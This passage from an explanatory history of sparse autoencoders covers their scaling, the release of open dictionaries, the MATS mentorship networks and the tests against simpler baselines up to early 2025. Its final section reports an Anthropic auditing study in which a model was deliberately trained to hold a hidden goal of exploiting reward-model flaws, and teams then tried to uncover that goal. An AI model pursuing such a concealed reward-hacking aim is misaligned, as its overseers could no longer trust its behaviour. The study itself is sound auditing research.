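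The number of tokens needed to train a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4 grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Computation per token also grows in proportion to the number of latents, so doubling the dictionary slightly more than triples the total computation. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. In their tests, up to 90% of latents stopped activating without countermeasures. With them, 7% of latents in the largest dictionary were dead, compared with about 65% in Anthropic's largest.

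OpenAI announced this work on 6 June 2024. Willison (2024), in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, described it as similar to the result Anthropic had announced for Claude 3 Sonnet a few weeks earlier. A project of this size could hardly have started after the Sonnet paper appeared, so OpenAI's researchers almost certainly chose SAEs because of the 2023 papers and their own experiments. Their result was also new evidence, since a second laboratory had scaled the method on a different commercial model. OpenAI released its code, SAEs for GPT-2 small and a website for browsing the GPT-4 latents, but outsiders could not run GPT-4 with the SAE inserted, so they could check no more of the result than they could for Sonnet.

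### Ready-made dictionaries and tools

Researchers without access to a commercial model mostly started with GPT-2 small. Training a dictionary of about 50,000 latents for this model took some 20 hours on one rented GPU and cost roughly ten dollars. The *GPT2-Small* page on the interpretability website Neuronpedia lists five sets of dictionaries from between February and July 2024. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, released the first and the last. The others came from a paper on attention layers, from Apollo Research and from OpenAI.

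With larger models, cost was an obstacle to the method's spread. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that SAEs, unlike linear probes and steering vectors, can be very expensive to train, and that this limited research outside industry. They therefore trained a large collection of SAEs and released it for free.

The collection covers Gemma 2, a family of Google models with open weights. Each layer of these models has an attention part and a part made of neurons. For the 2B and 9B models, which have 68 layers between them, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of each part and on the residual stream after every layer. They used two dictionary sizes at each place, so the main release has more than 400 SAEs. These contain more than 30 million latents in total, although the researchers expect many to overlap. Including versions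 at different levels of sparsity, there are more than 2,000 SAEs. For the 27B model, DeepMind trained SAEs at only three layers.

Few university groups could have managed a project the size of Gemma Scope. According to the paper, it used over 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives a figure of about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, not counting part of that model's training. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, which the announcement compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. The activations for a single location in the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes, and training one SAE there without delays required reading from disk at more than a gibibyte per second.

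An academic consortium from Fudan University and two research institutes in Shanghai produced a comparable suite on a smaller scale. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weights model from Meta, covering four places in each of 32 layers with two dictionary sizes. They wanted to save other researchers from training the same SAEs again, and hoped that a shared set would give the field a "common language". They selected latents as OpenAI did, took the length of the dictionary entries into account as Anthropic did, and after training converted the SAEs to the thresholds that DeepMind used. The table draws on their comparison of this suite with the three others.

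| Trained by | Language model | Can outsiders run the model? | Layers covered | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | No | One, in the middle | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | No | One, five-sixths of the way through | 128,000 to 16 million |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Yes | All | 16,000 to about 1 million |
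| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | All | 32,000 and 128,000 |

The companies with closed models trained very large dictionaries at a single layer. The open suites have smaller dictionaries but cover every layer, which suits anyone who wants to follow a computation through the network.

Software made the open dictionaries easier to use. *SAELens*, a programming library maintained by Bloom and David Chanin, lets researchers download trained SAEs, analyse them and train new ones. Neuronpedia displays latents in a web browser. It began by crowdsourcing explanations of neurons, partly through a game, which collected over 10,000 explanations. In early 2024, according to Neuronpedia's own history, it dropped the game at Bloom's direction and turned to supporting researchers.

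In *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024), Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom described a new plan for the site, which would host SAEs and show a page for each latent with the passages that activated it most. Neuronpedia used Callum McDougall's open-source version of the pages Anthropic had designed for its own latents, so many people who looked at latents in GPT-2 saw them in a layout modelled on Anthropic's. Lin and Bloom also let visitors enter their own text to see whether a latent activated, because the strongest examples can mislead.

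A student can start using these tools in an afternoon. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes free tools "with no setup and no GPU", and Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* says readers can explore Gemma Scope there without writing code. The student can also download a dictionary. The smallest ones for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 latents for activations of 2,304 numbers, so the encoder and decoder together contain about 75 million weights, a file of around 300 megabytes. Over the next few days, the student can look for a latent that responds to some topic, steer the model with it, or compare it with a probe.

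Training a different dictionary for a large model is much harder, which limits what the student can conclude. If the downloaded SAE has no good latent for some concept, the method may be the problem, or the dictionary may have been too small or trained on the wrong text. Lieberum and colleagues found, for example, that their SAEs did worst on a collection of multilingual texts, probably because the training data was mostly English. The direct way to find out is to train another SAE with more latents or other data, but only a few organisations could easily do that for a model like Gemma 2 9B.

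The free dictionaries spared researchers from training their own SAEs, but that is no evidence that SAEs are worth using. It only removed a disadvantage relative to probes and steering vectors, which already took little compute. DeepMind also had a reason to give the dictionaries away that was unrelated to how well SAEs work. It wrote in its announcement that it hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research. Lieberum and colleagues, who released millions of latents, acknowledged that the field had no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE.

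The same supply of free dictionaries also made it easier to find the weaknesses of SAEs. The open problems Nanda listed for the *Gemma Scope* paper include whether SAEs really find the concepts a model uses and how they compare with fair baselines on real tasks. Lin and Bloom's announcement addressed what would happen "if SAEs suck". They were cautiously optimistic, and hoped their platform would help people find out quickly if the method was bad. Some critical work did depend on these dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues examined Gemma Scope latents and argued that current SAEs fall short as probing tools.

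DeepMind kept releasing dictionaries after its team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025 it released *Gemma Scope 2* for the whole Gemma 3 family, and Google's *Gemma Scope* page describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of those models. Newcomers can therefore still start with ready-made dictionaries.

### Mentors and their students

Many of the people who used these tools learned to do research in the MATS programme, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. MATS cohorts now spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, and some fellows continue for another six to twelve months in London. According to MATS's review of its winter 2023–24 cohort, Nanda's scholars first took a month-long remote course, ending in a research sprint that helped decide who went on to the main programme.

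One group from the programme's cohort that winter had already trained SAEs on the attention layers of a small model. In *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, the group reported interpretable latents in every layer of a larger model and made its SAEs freely available. Bloom was also a MATS scholar under Nanda when he and Lin relaunched Neuronpedia.

Several later papers tried to improve the design. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced the BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed the Matryoshka SAE to keep latents from splitting or absorbing one another as dictionaries grow. Bussmann and Adam Karvonen, another fellow, worked on it with Nanda.

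Other MATS projects evaluated SAEs. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) compared them with dictionaries built from supervised data, and its two main contributors thank MATS for making their collaboration possible. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues automated a test in which someone removes misleading cues from a classifier by switching off irrelevant latents, replacing the human judge with a language model. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues studied probing, also in MATS, and found that adding SAEs to simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. Nanda, named in the paper as "primary senior author", supervised this study, which became one of the main papers against SAEs. He was also the mentor most closely associated with SAEs, and had led the DeepMind team that supplied the dictionaries.

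Nanda had a large influence on the field. In 2025 he wrote in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that over three years he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, some of them unrelated to SAEs. His programme continued to take beginners. According to the listing *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, applicants that year did a 12-to-20-hour research task. About 32 would join an online phase, and about eight of those would continue to the research phase in Berkeley.

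Someone who has studied interpretability for a month cannot judge whether SAEs are the best thing to work on, and can reasonably rely on a mentor who has thought about it for years. But the student then receives the mentor's conclusion and perhaps only part of the reasoning behind it. If 50 students choose a topic on one person's advice, their choices are little more evidence of its value than that person's opinion alone. In 2024 a newcomer who came across SAEs in MATS, on Neuronpedia and in Gemma Scope might have mistaken these for three separate endorsements, because Nanda had mentored Bloom, who directed Neuronpedia, and had helped to lead Gemma Scope.

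A mentor can also lead students away from a topic. In early 2025 Nanda published *MATS Applications*, a list of research areas for people applying to work with him. The first area was models that produce a long chain of reasoning before answering, which he thought people understood very little about.

Some SAE researchers did not come through Nanda. Anish Mudide wrote about SAEs as a MATS fellow without working with him. Mudide, Engels and colleagues proposed the Switch SAE, which reduces computation by sending each activation to one of several smaller SAEs. *SplInterp* (2025), a theoretical paper on SAEs, was written by researchers who met on the Discord server of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. The University of Birmingham and an Irish research agency funded them. Zhengfu He and colleagues worked in Shanghai. Researchers like these probably learned about SAEs from published work,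 which makes their decisions to work on SAEs more independent of any one mentor, although not of Anthropic.

Funders concerned with AI safety often paid for SAE work. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Neuronpedia for a year. Karvonen's *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) had support from an Open Philanthropy grant and computing donated by Lambda Labs, a cloud company. Such grants allow people to work on SAEs outside a company. The acknowledgements include no reasons for the awards, which could reflect confidence in SAEs or simply in the applicants.

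### Jobs and conferences

The job market gave newcomers another reason to learn the method. In their April 2024 update, Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic estimated that the world had perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's team had 17 people, about a third of that number. It had hired ten people in 2023 and expected to keep growing substantially into 2025. Its three main interpretability teams worked on dictionary learning, attention and circuits. Job seekers could see that the largest known employer in the field wanted people for this work, even if they doubted the evidence for the method.

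Several people did move into such jobs after doing SAE research elsewhere. Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the September 2023 paper, was writing for Anthropic's updates by April 2024. Nanda wrote in 2025 that seven of his former scholars did interpretability research at leading AI companies. One was Arthur Conmy, who worked on Gemma Scope and by then led an applied interpretability team at DeepMind. According to MATS, Bloom became head of model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. MATS also reports that a scholar in its summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

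None of these sources explains why an employer chose a particular person. Cunningham and Bloom had built things that other researchers used, which would be a good reason to hire them in any field. The moves show that people who worked on SAEs could get jobs, but not whether SAE work improved their chances more than equally good work on something else. Answering that would require comparing them with interpretability researchers who had other specialities.

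Peer review played little part in the method's early spread. Anthropic published its two long papers and its updates on its own website, and Bloom, Nanda and the MATS scholars posted much of their early work on online forums, where readers commented in public, sometimes within days. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues came out in September 2023 but reached ICLR only in 2024, when other groups were already training SAEs.

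Once SAE papers went through review, conferences also accepted critical ones. Patrick Leask and Noura Al Moubayed presented *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* at ICLR 2025, according to the AI Forensics website. The index ML Anthology lists the probing paper by Kantamneni and colleagues among those of ICML 2025. These cases are evidence against the idea that reviewers blocked criticism of SAEs, but they cannot show whether SAE papers were, on average, more likely to be accepted than papers on other interpretability methods. ICLR publishes its rejected submissions, so someone could compare the acceptance rates.

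## What had tests of the method shown by March 2025?

Researchers who took up SAEs in early 2024 had little evidence for them besides readable latents and striking edits. People tested the method much harder over the following year, and most of the results against it appeared between August 2024 and February 2025. A choice that looks careless from March 2025 may therefore have been reasonable when it was made.

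### An early success on a practical problem

One of the first practical tests went well. In March 2024 Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues released *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which traced a model's behaviour through SAE latents. They applied this to a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels did not show whether it should learn profession or gender. A person inspected the latents the classifier depended on and switched off those related to gender. The edited classifier relied much less on gender and became better at recognising professions.

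A linear probe trained on the same labels could not have done this alone, because the profession and gender labels were identical. The person editing the classifier could separate the two only because the latents were readable. The result covered only one classifier. Nearly a year later, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues listed three cases in which SAEs had helped on a practical task: this one, a study that used SAEs to find undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and a late-2024 study of computer code. They noted that each examined one example in detail and that the baselines varied in rigour.

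### The strong feature hypothesis, August 2024

The first influential criticism was a forum post with no experiment, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024). Lewis Smith was a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team and had worked on Gemma Scope, but he was speaking for himself. He thought the evidence supported well the claim that networks represent many properties as directions. He doubted that everything a network represents is a direction, and that each direction must stand for something a person can understand by itself. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of latents would describe the model completely.

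Smith thought few researchers would defend this position if someone spelled it out, but that their plans relied on it. Elhage and colleagues' idea of listing every feature and checking each for danger makes little sense without it. In July 2024 Chris Olah had written on the Transformer Circuits Thread that Anthropic's work on superposition built heavily on the intuition that directions are the meaningful units.

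Smith's first objection was that there may be no natural list of simple concepts to find. "Dog" seems simple, but so does "greyhound", and it is unclear whether a network should have a direction for each. He imagined a model that uses six directions to represent coloured shapes, one for each of three colours and three shapes. A larger SAE could instead learn nine latents, one for each combination. The sparsity penalty would encourage this, since a red square would then need one active latent instead of two. The larger dictionary would look more detailed but would hide the fact that the model represents colour and shape separately.

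He also pointed out that a network may use variables with no counterpart in the text. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times relies on a counter that corresponds to nothing in its input or output. Researchers who name a latent by reading the passages that activate it most would probably fail to understand one that worked like this.

The most basic objection came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing a statement of it anywhere. A chess player could look up the rule for how knights move, or could have a set of habits that together produce only legal knight moves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, owes much of its strength to searching through possible continuations. When it prefers a move because of a long search, the fact that the move is better may not be readable anywhere in its network.

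Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had found no latents for some London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet, and took this as a sign that a full dictionary would have to be far larger. Smith replied that such gaps prove there are more latents to find only if every piece of knowledge must have its own direction. If some knowledge exists only in how the network behaves, no dictionary of any size will contain it.

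Smith's arguments weaken the hope of finding the network's own variables, but they have much less bearing on whether SAEs are useful. Smith wrote that SAEs could be a good direction without the strong hypothesis. His post offered few experiments that could settle the matter. In the comments he suggested that if a model had a single true set of features, the measures of an SAE's quality might change abruptly once the dictionary reached the right size, but he knew of no one who had seen this even in toy models. Cunningham and colleagues had already found a smooth trade-off in 2023.

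Smith's August 2024 post probably gave readers a milder warning than he believed was warranted. He later wrote that he had hedged to avoid publishing a post titled "here's why SAEs are doomed", and that he should have called the hypothesis wrong outright.

### Feature absorption, September 2024

A month later, in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed a specific way in which a latent can mislead, which they called feature absorption. Two of them, David Chanin and Joseph Bloom, built some of the field's most widely used SAE software.

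Suppose a network represents "starts with S" as a direction s and "the word short" as a perpendicular direction h, both of length 1. The activation is s on the token "sand" and s + h on "short", which has both features. An SAE with entries s and h reconstructs both activations exactly, with one active latent for "sand" and two for "short".

If the combined entry (s + h)/√2, which also has length 1, replaces h, the SAE can rebuild "short" exactly from this entry alone, with a coefficient of √2. The sum of the coefficients falls from 2 to about 1.41, and the number of active latents from two to one. Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, but the one with the combined entry has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The "starts with S" latent must now stay inactive on "short", or the decoder would add s twice. A researcher who saw that latent respond to "sand", "snake" and "silver"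 would label it "starts with S" without noticing the exception.

Absorption adds no error here because "short" always starts with S. If h sometimes occurred without s, the combined entry would add an unwanted s. Absorption therefore arises when one feature implies another, as "greyhound" implies "dog". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. When one feature, present 5% of the time, occurred only together with another that was present 25% of the time, the latent for the more common feature became inactive whenever the rarer one was present, and the entry for the rarer feature pointed along the sum of the two directions.

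They looked for the same thing in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope dictionaries and a question with a known answer, which letter a word starts with. In one dictionary for layer 3, a single latent seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, a measure that is high only if the latent is active on most of the right words and rarely on the wrong ones. In a test prompt, the latent was active on other words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent that responds to variants of "short" was active instead.

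The researchers then checked whether this narrower latent carried the missing information. A linear probe had found a "starts with S" direction, and the narrower latent's entry overlapped with it only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did. But the narrower latent was about five times as strongly active, so it supplied about the same amount of that direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but this had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's entry.

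Absorption differs from the feature splitting that Anthropic had described. In another dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found an example of splitting, with one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A researcher can easily find both and combine them. The gaps left by absorption are much harder to find because they don't show up in the main latent's strongest examples.

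The group reported absorption in every language model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity would probably not solve the problem. No Gemma Scope SAE matched a linear probe on the first-letter task. Spelling is an easy test, and the group chose it because the right answers are known, so the result doesn't show how often absorption affects concepts that matter for safety. But deception has many specific forms, and a latent for deception could be inactive on any form that has its own latent. Anyone using that latent to detect deception would have no warning that it was missing those cases.

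### The first comparisons with simpler tools, autumn 2024

In the same month, Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger tested whether SAE latents can separate a model's information about a city's country from its information about the city's continent. They used GPT-2 small and four public sets of SAEs. For each set, they learned which latents to copy from one city to another to change the model's answer about the country but not the continent, or the reverse. As a baseline, they did the same with the model's neurons. They also used a supervised method that searches for suitable directions, to see how well the task could be done. The SAEs struggled to match the neurons, and none came close to the supervised directions.

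This result is awkward for SAEs because Bricken and colleagues had used neurons as their main comparison and found latents far easier to interpret. Latents that were easier to interpret were apparently not always better places to intervene. However, the test covered only one small model, one kind of fact, and early SAEs.

Unlearning, which means removing some of a model's knowledge while leaving the rest intact, was a more practical test of SAEs. In October 2024 Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy tried to make two small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon, measuring the effect with multiple-choice questions. Setting the relevant latents to zero did not work. Holding a latent at a negative value removed some of the knowledge, with few side effects outside biology. But covering several topics meant altering several latents at once, which caused side effects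 at least as large as those of an existing technique that retrains the model. They concluded that either SAEs or the methods for intervening on them would have to improve before SAEs could compete with retraining.

That autumn, Anthropic also published mixed evidence. One of its teams reported that, on a single dataset, SAE latents used as classifiers slightly outperformed probes on raw activations. Another, led by Esin Durmus, studied steering as a way to reduce social bias and found that strong steering damaged the model's abilities, which also happens with steering vectors made without SAEs.

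The clearest success for SAEs came in late 2024, when Adam Karvonen and colleagues used one to try to stop a model from writing code with regular expressions, which are compact patterns for searching text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on which SAEs otherwise did poorly, describes the SAE's performance as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no competing method did better on one goal without doing worse on another. The conditions suited an SAE unusually well because the unwanted behaviour was narrow and easy to recognise, and labelled examples were scarce, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, which left little data for training other methods. Still, the task was real and the SAE was compared with real baselines, so the result is evidence against the view that SAEs were useless.

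### Are the latents the model's own?

Three papers from January and February 2025 tested whether what SAEs find belongs to the model or depends on the SAE. In the first, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and the same data, changing only the random starting weights. If an SAE recovered the model's true features, each run should find roughly the same ones. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. TopK SAEs reconstruct activations better than the older ReLU type, but they varied more from run to run, even at the same sparsity.

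Bricken and colleagues had found similar latents in two separately trained models and took this as a sign that features exist beyond a single model. They chose which examples to study, including a latent for Arabic script, and Paulo and Belrose's result suggests that such latents may be unusually stable. The other 70% may still be meaningful, because two runs could each find a different part of a very large set of real features, or divide the same activity in different but equally readable ways. Either way, one SAE would not provide the complete list that Elhage and colleagues had hoped for. Paulo and Belrose recommended treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activations.

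Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and labelled the latents automatically. The labels scored about as well as those for trained models, and the other standard measures were broadly similar. A high label score alone therefore does not show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's 2023 control experiment, in which an SAE trained on a model with shuffled weights found mostly single-token latents. The two results are compatible if such latents are easy to describe, since a latent active only on the word "the" would get an excellent label score. Text itself has plenty of structure, and random weights preserve some of it. Anthropic had found the difference by reading the latents, but an automatic score can miss it. In 2026, researchers randomised the SAE instead of the model.

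Leask, Bussmann and colleagues then examined whether an SAE's latents are complete and whether they are atomic, meaning that they can't be divided further. Several of them had helped to develop or spread SAEs, including Lee Sharkey, Joseph Bloom and Neel Nanda. They tested completeness by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these only duplicated information that the smaller SAE already captured, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information.

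Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the dictionary entries of the first. Many entries were combinations of simpler ones. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Making a dictionary larger fills gaps but can also produce more of these compounds, as one would expect from Smith's example of coloured shapes. The researchers suggested choosing whatever size suits the task, or looking for a different method if the goal is to find the model's basic units.

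By mid-February 2025, the three studies together had made it hard to defend the hope that dictionary entries are the variables the network computes with. They left open the other hope, that SAEs are good enough tools, because none of them compared SAEs with another method on a practical task.

### Steering and detection in AxBench, January 2025

Much of the evidence came from AxBench, in which Wu and colleagues at Stanford University compared SAEs with about a dozen other ways of detecting a concept in text or making a model write about it. For each layer they tested in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote 144 training texts for each concept, half with the concept and half without. The data for one concept cost less than a cent.

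In the detection test, a method had to recognise new texts containing the concept. Some of the texts without the concept were made deliberately difficult by using a related word in a different sense. The score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

The steering test used everyday instructions, and each method had to bring the concept into the model's reply. A language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which gives low ratings more weight than an ordinary average does, and a single 0 made the whole score 0. For each concept and method, they chose the steering strength on half the instructions and scored the result on the other half.

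| Method | Used for each concept | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Example texts | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | Labelled texts | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | Labelled texts | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | Nothing | 0.695 | 0.165 |
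| SAE latent picked with labelled texts | Labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Labelled texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Labelled texts | 0.914 | Not tested |

The figures are averages over both models. The comparison most damaging to SAEs is with the difference between average activations, a very simple method that Templeton and colleagues had tried on Claude with a handful of examples and found inadequate. With 144 examples, it beat SAEs by a wide margin on detection and in about 59% of steering comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Prompting steered far better than either. Probes were excellent detectors but steered worse than SAEs, so the results do not show that supervised directions are always better.

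Some of the SAE's failure at detection came from the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to pick the best latent for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries usually contained a much better latent than the one whose description matched. They acknowledged that Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions lean towards individual words and miss more abstract meanings. But a researcher with labelled texts does not need an SAE for detection, and counting words scored 0.914.

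Picking latents this way did not improve steering, where the score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) later offered an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They distinguished latents that are active when a concept appears in the input from latents that make the model write about it. Latents that scored highly only on the first measure steered badly, even when they looked relevant, while those that scored highly on the second steered much better. AxBench had chosen latents by how well they recognised a concept, then tested how well they made the model write about it.

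That explanation came in May 2025, and a full reply followed a year later. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to the tags that people had given their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. They kept only tags that appeared on at least 50 posts, discarded latents with little effect on the output, and took the 50 best matches in each forum. They also set the steering strength separately for each latent. On several forums, their latents scored about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench. Removing the check on each latent's effect made only a modest difference, which suggests that better labels accounted for much of the improvement.

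The reply's title somewhat overstates these results. Jørgensen and Hansen say that their latents still do not fully compete with prompting, and they call steering with latents a form of controlled damage to the model. Their LoRA score was measured on AxBench's concepts rather than the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the simpler tags than it had in AxBench, so LoRA might have as well. Selecting the 50 best matches also made the test easier, because it showed only what SAEs can do for concepts they happen to represent well. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept has to use whatever latent is available.

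Nobody had this reply in early 2025. A careful reader could see that SAEs had lost badly to simple methods and that poor descriptions of SAE features might explain part of the loss. Wu and colleagues had included their own method in the comparison, so they had a reason to want existing methods to look weak, but the baselines that beat SAEs most clearly were prompting, fine-tuning and difference-in-means.

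### Probing in difficult conditions, February 2025

Bricken and colleagues had argued that a good dictionary gives researchers meaningful pieces to work with, which should help detection most when data are poor. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had made the front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another. For most experiments they used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and they repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

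To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts, then fitted a simple classifier to them. They compared it with five baseline classifiers trained on the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression, the usual linear probe, to small neural networks.

A researcher who tries many SAEs on 113 datasets and reports the best test scores will find some wins by luck. To prevent this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each dataset using only separate validation data, then measured how well it did on the test data. They did this once with only the five baselines to choose from and again with SAE probes added. If SAEs help, the second result should be better.

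| Condition | What the experimenters changed | Comparison | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Options with and without SAE probes | Slightly worse with them |
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 examples | Options with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | From 5% to 95% "yes" examples | Options with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
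| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Changed test data | Eight datasets with altered test texts | SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

In ordinary conditions, an SAE probe did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options made the average test result slightly worse. In the harder conditions, researchers would have chosen SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, still without an average benefit. For the last two conditions, the validation data would not have resembled the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

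One latent failed when the test data changed. It detected the phrase "living room" in English text almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages, and the latent was most active on English and not active on French at all. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent, by contrast, had been active on the same subject in several languages. A latent for an idea and a latent for its English name can therefore look alike in tests that use only English.

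#### Gains that disappeared

Anthropic's team had reported that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones when the SAE probes used each latent's highest value over the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues had been using only the last token. When they switched to combining tokens, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines were still using only the last token. Once they let the baselines learn which tokens to attend to, and chose between methods fairly, the share fell to 8.7%. They thought Anthropic's result might reflect its choice of dataset or a weak way of combining tokens for the baseline, but they could not check without access to the data.

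Similarly, SAEs helped the researchers find errors in the datasets, but ordinary logistic regression, examined carefully, led them to the same problems. In a well-known grammar dataset, a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences disagreed with many labels, and the sentences often did look ungrammatical. Three language models, voting on 1,000 random sentences from the whole dataset, disagreed with 25% of the labels. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a latent for punctuation led the researchers to discover that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

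The SAE kept some advantages. On the sentences whose labels the language models rejected, the grammar latent agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often than the baseline did. Latents were also easier to inspect, because Neuronpedia had already collected their examples and an SAE can point to several separate cues rather than the single direction a classifier gives. A benchmark of how quickly people find an unexpected problem might have favoured SAEs, but none existed.

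The researchers also compared eight types of SAE, from the original ReLU design of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024. Newer types did slightly better in ordinary conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the work on SAEs during 2024 had aimed to improve reconstruction at the same sparsity, and on this evidence it had done little for probing.

Kantamneni and colleagues presented their study as one data point, not as a case against SAEs in general. They acknowledged that even the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage, in which case a perfect SAE would have failed the test too. They also cited a study by Gallifant and colleagues in which SAE probes with several modifications beat the baselines on safety-related datasets, although those baselines read only one token. They did show fairly conclusively that current SAEs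 are unlikely to help people who want to detect a known concept and have some labelled examples of it.

#### Why were there so few negative results?

Kantamneni and colleagues were surprised by how few negative results on practical tasks had been published. They knew of only two, the study of cities by Chaudhary and Geiger and the unlearning study by Farrell and colleagues. By then, many groups had been training, improving and releasing SAEs for more than a year. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether SAEs were "just one result away" from proving their worth or whether the field needed a different method.

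The count depends on what one includes. AxBench, which had appeared a few weeks earlier, cites four studies with mixed results for steering. The papers on absorption and on SAEs trained twice reported serious flaws but did not test a practical task. With these included, a reader in February 2025 had plenty of reasons for doubt. In August 2024, a reader had Smith's post and the limitations Anthropic and others had acknowledged, but almost no direct comparison with a strong baseline on a practical task.

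One explanation is that disappointing experiments went unpublished, though published work can't show how often that happened. Another is that few people had run the comparison, since most papers measured reconstruction or the readability of latents. The small number of positive results, which Kantamneni and colleagues put at three, fits this second explanation better, because researchers who ran many such tests and hid the failures would probably have had more successes to publish. The probing study suggests a third possibility, that researchers who stopped too early would have published a positive result in good faith. Each time the team checked, SAEs seemed to do better than the baseline, and the result changed only after more work on the baseline.

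### Anthropic's auditing game, March 2025

All of these comparisons tested SAEs on concepts that someone had already named, but the main argument for an unsupervised method had always been that it might reveal something nobody had thought to look for. In March 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a test much closer to that purpose.

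Researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal. They taught it about flaws in reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. It also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of scoring well with reward models rather than just a set of habits. Four teams who knew nothing about the goal or the training then investigated the model. Three found the hidden goal, using SAEs, analysis of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

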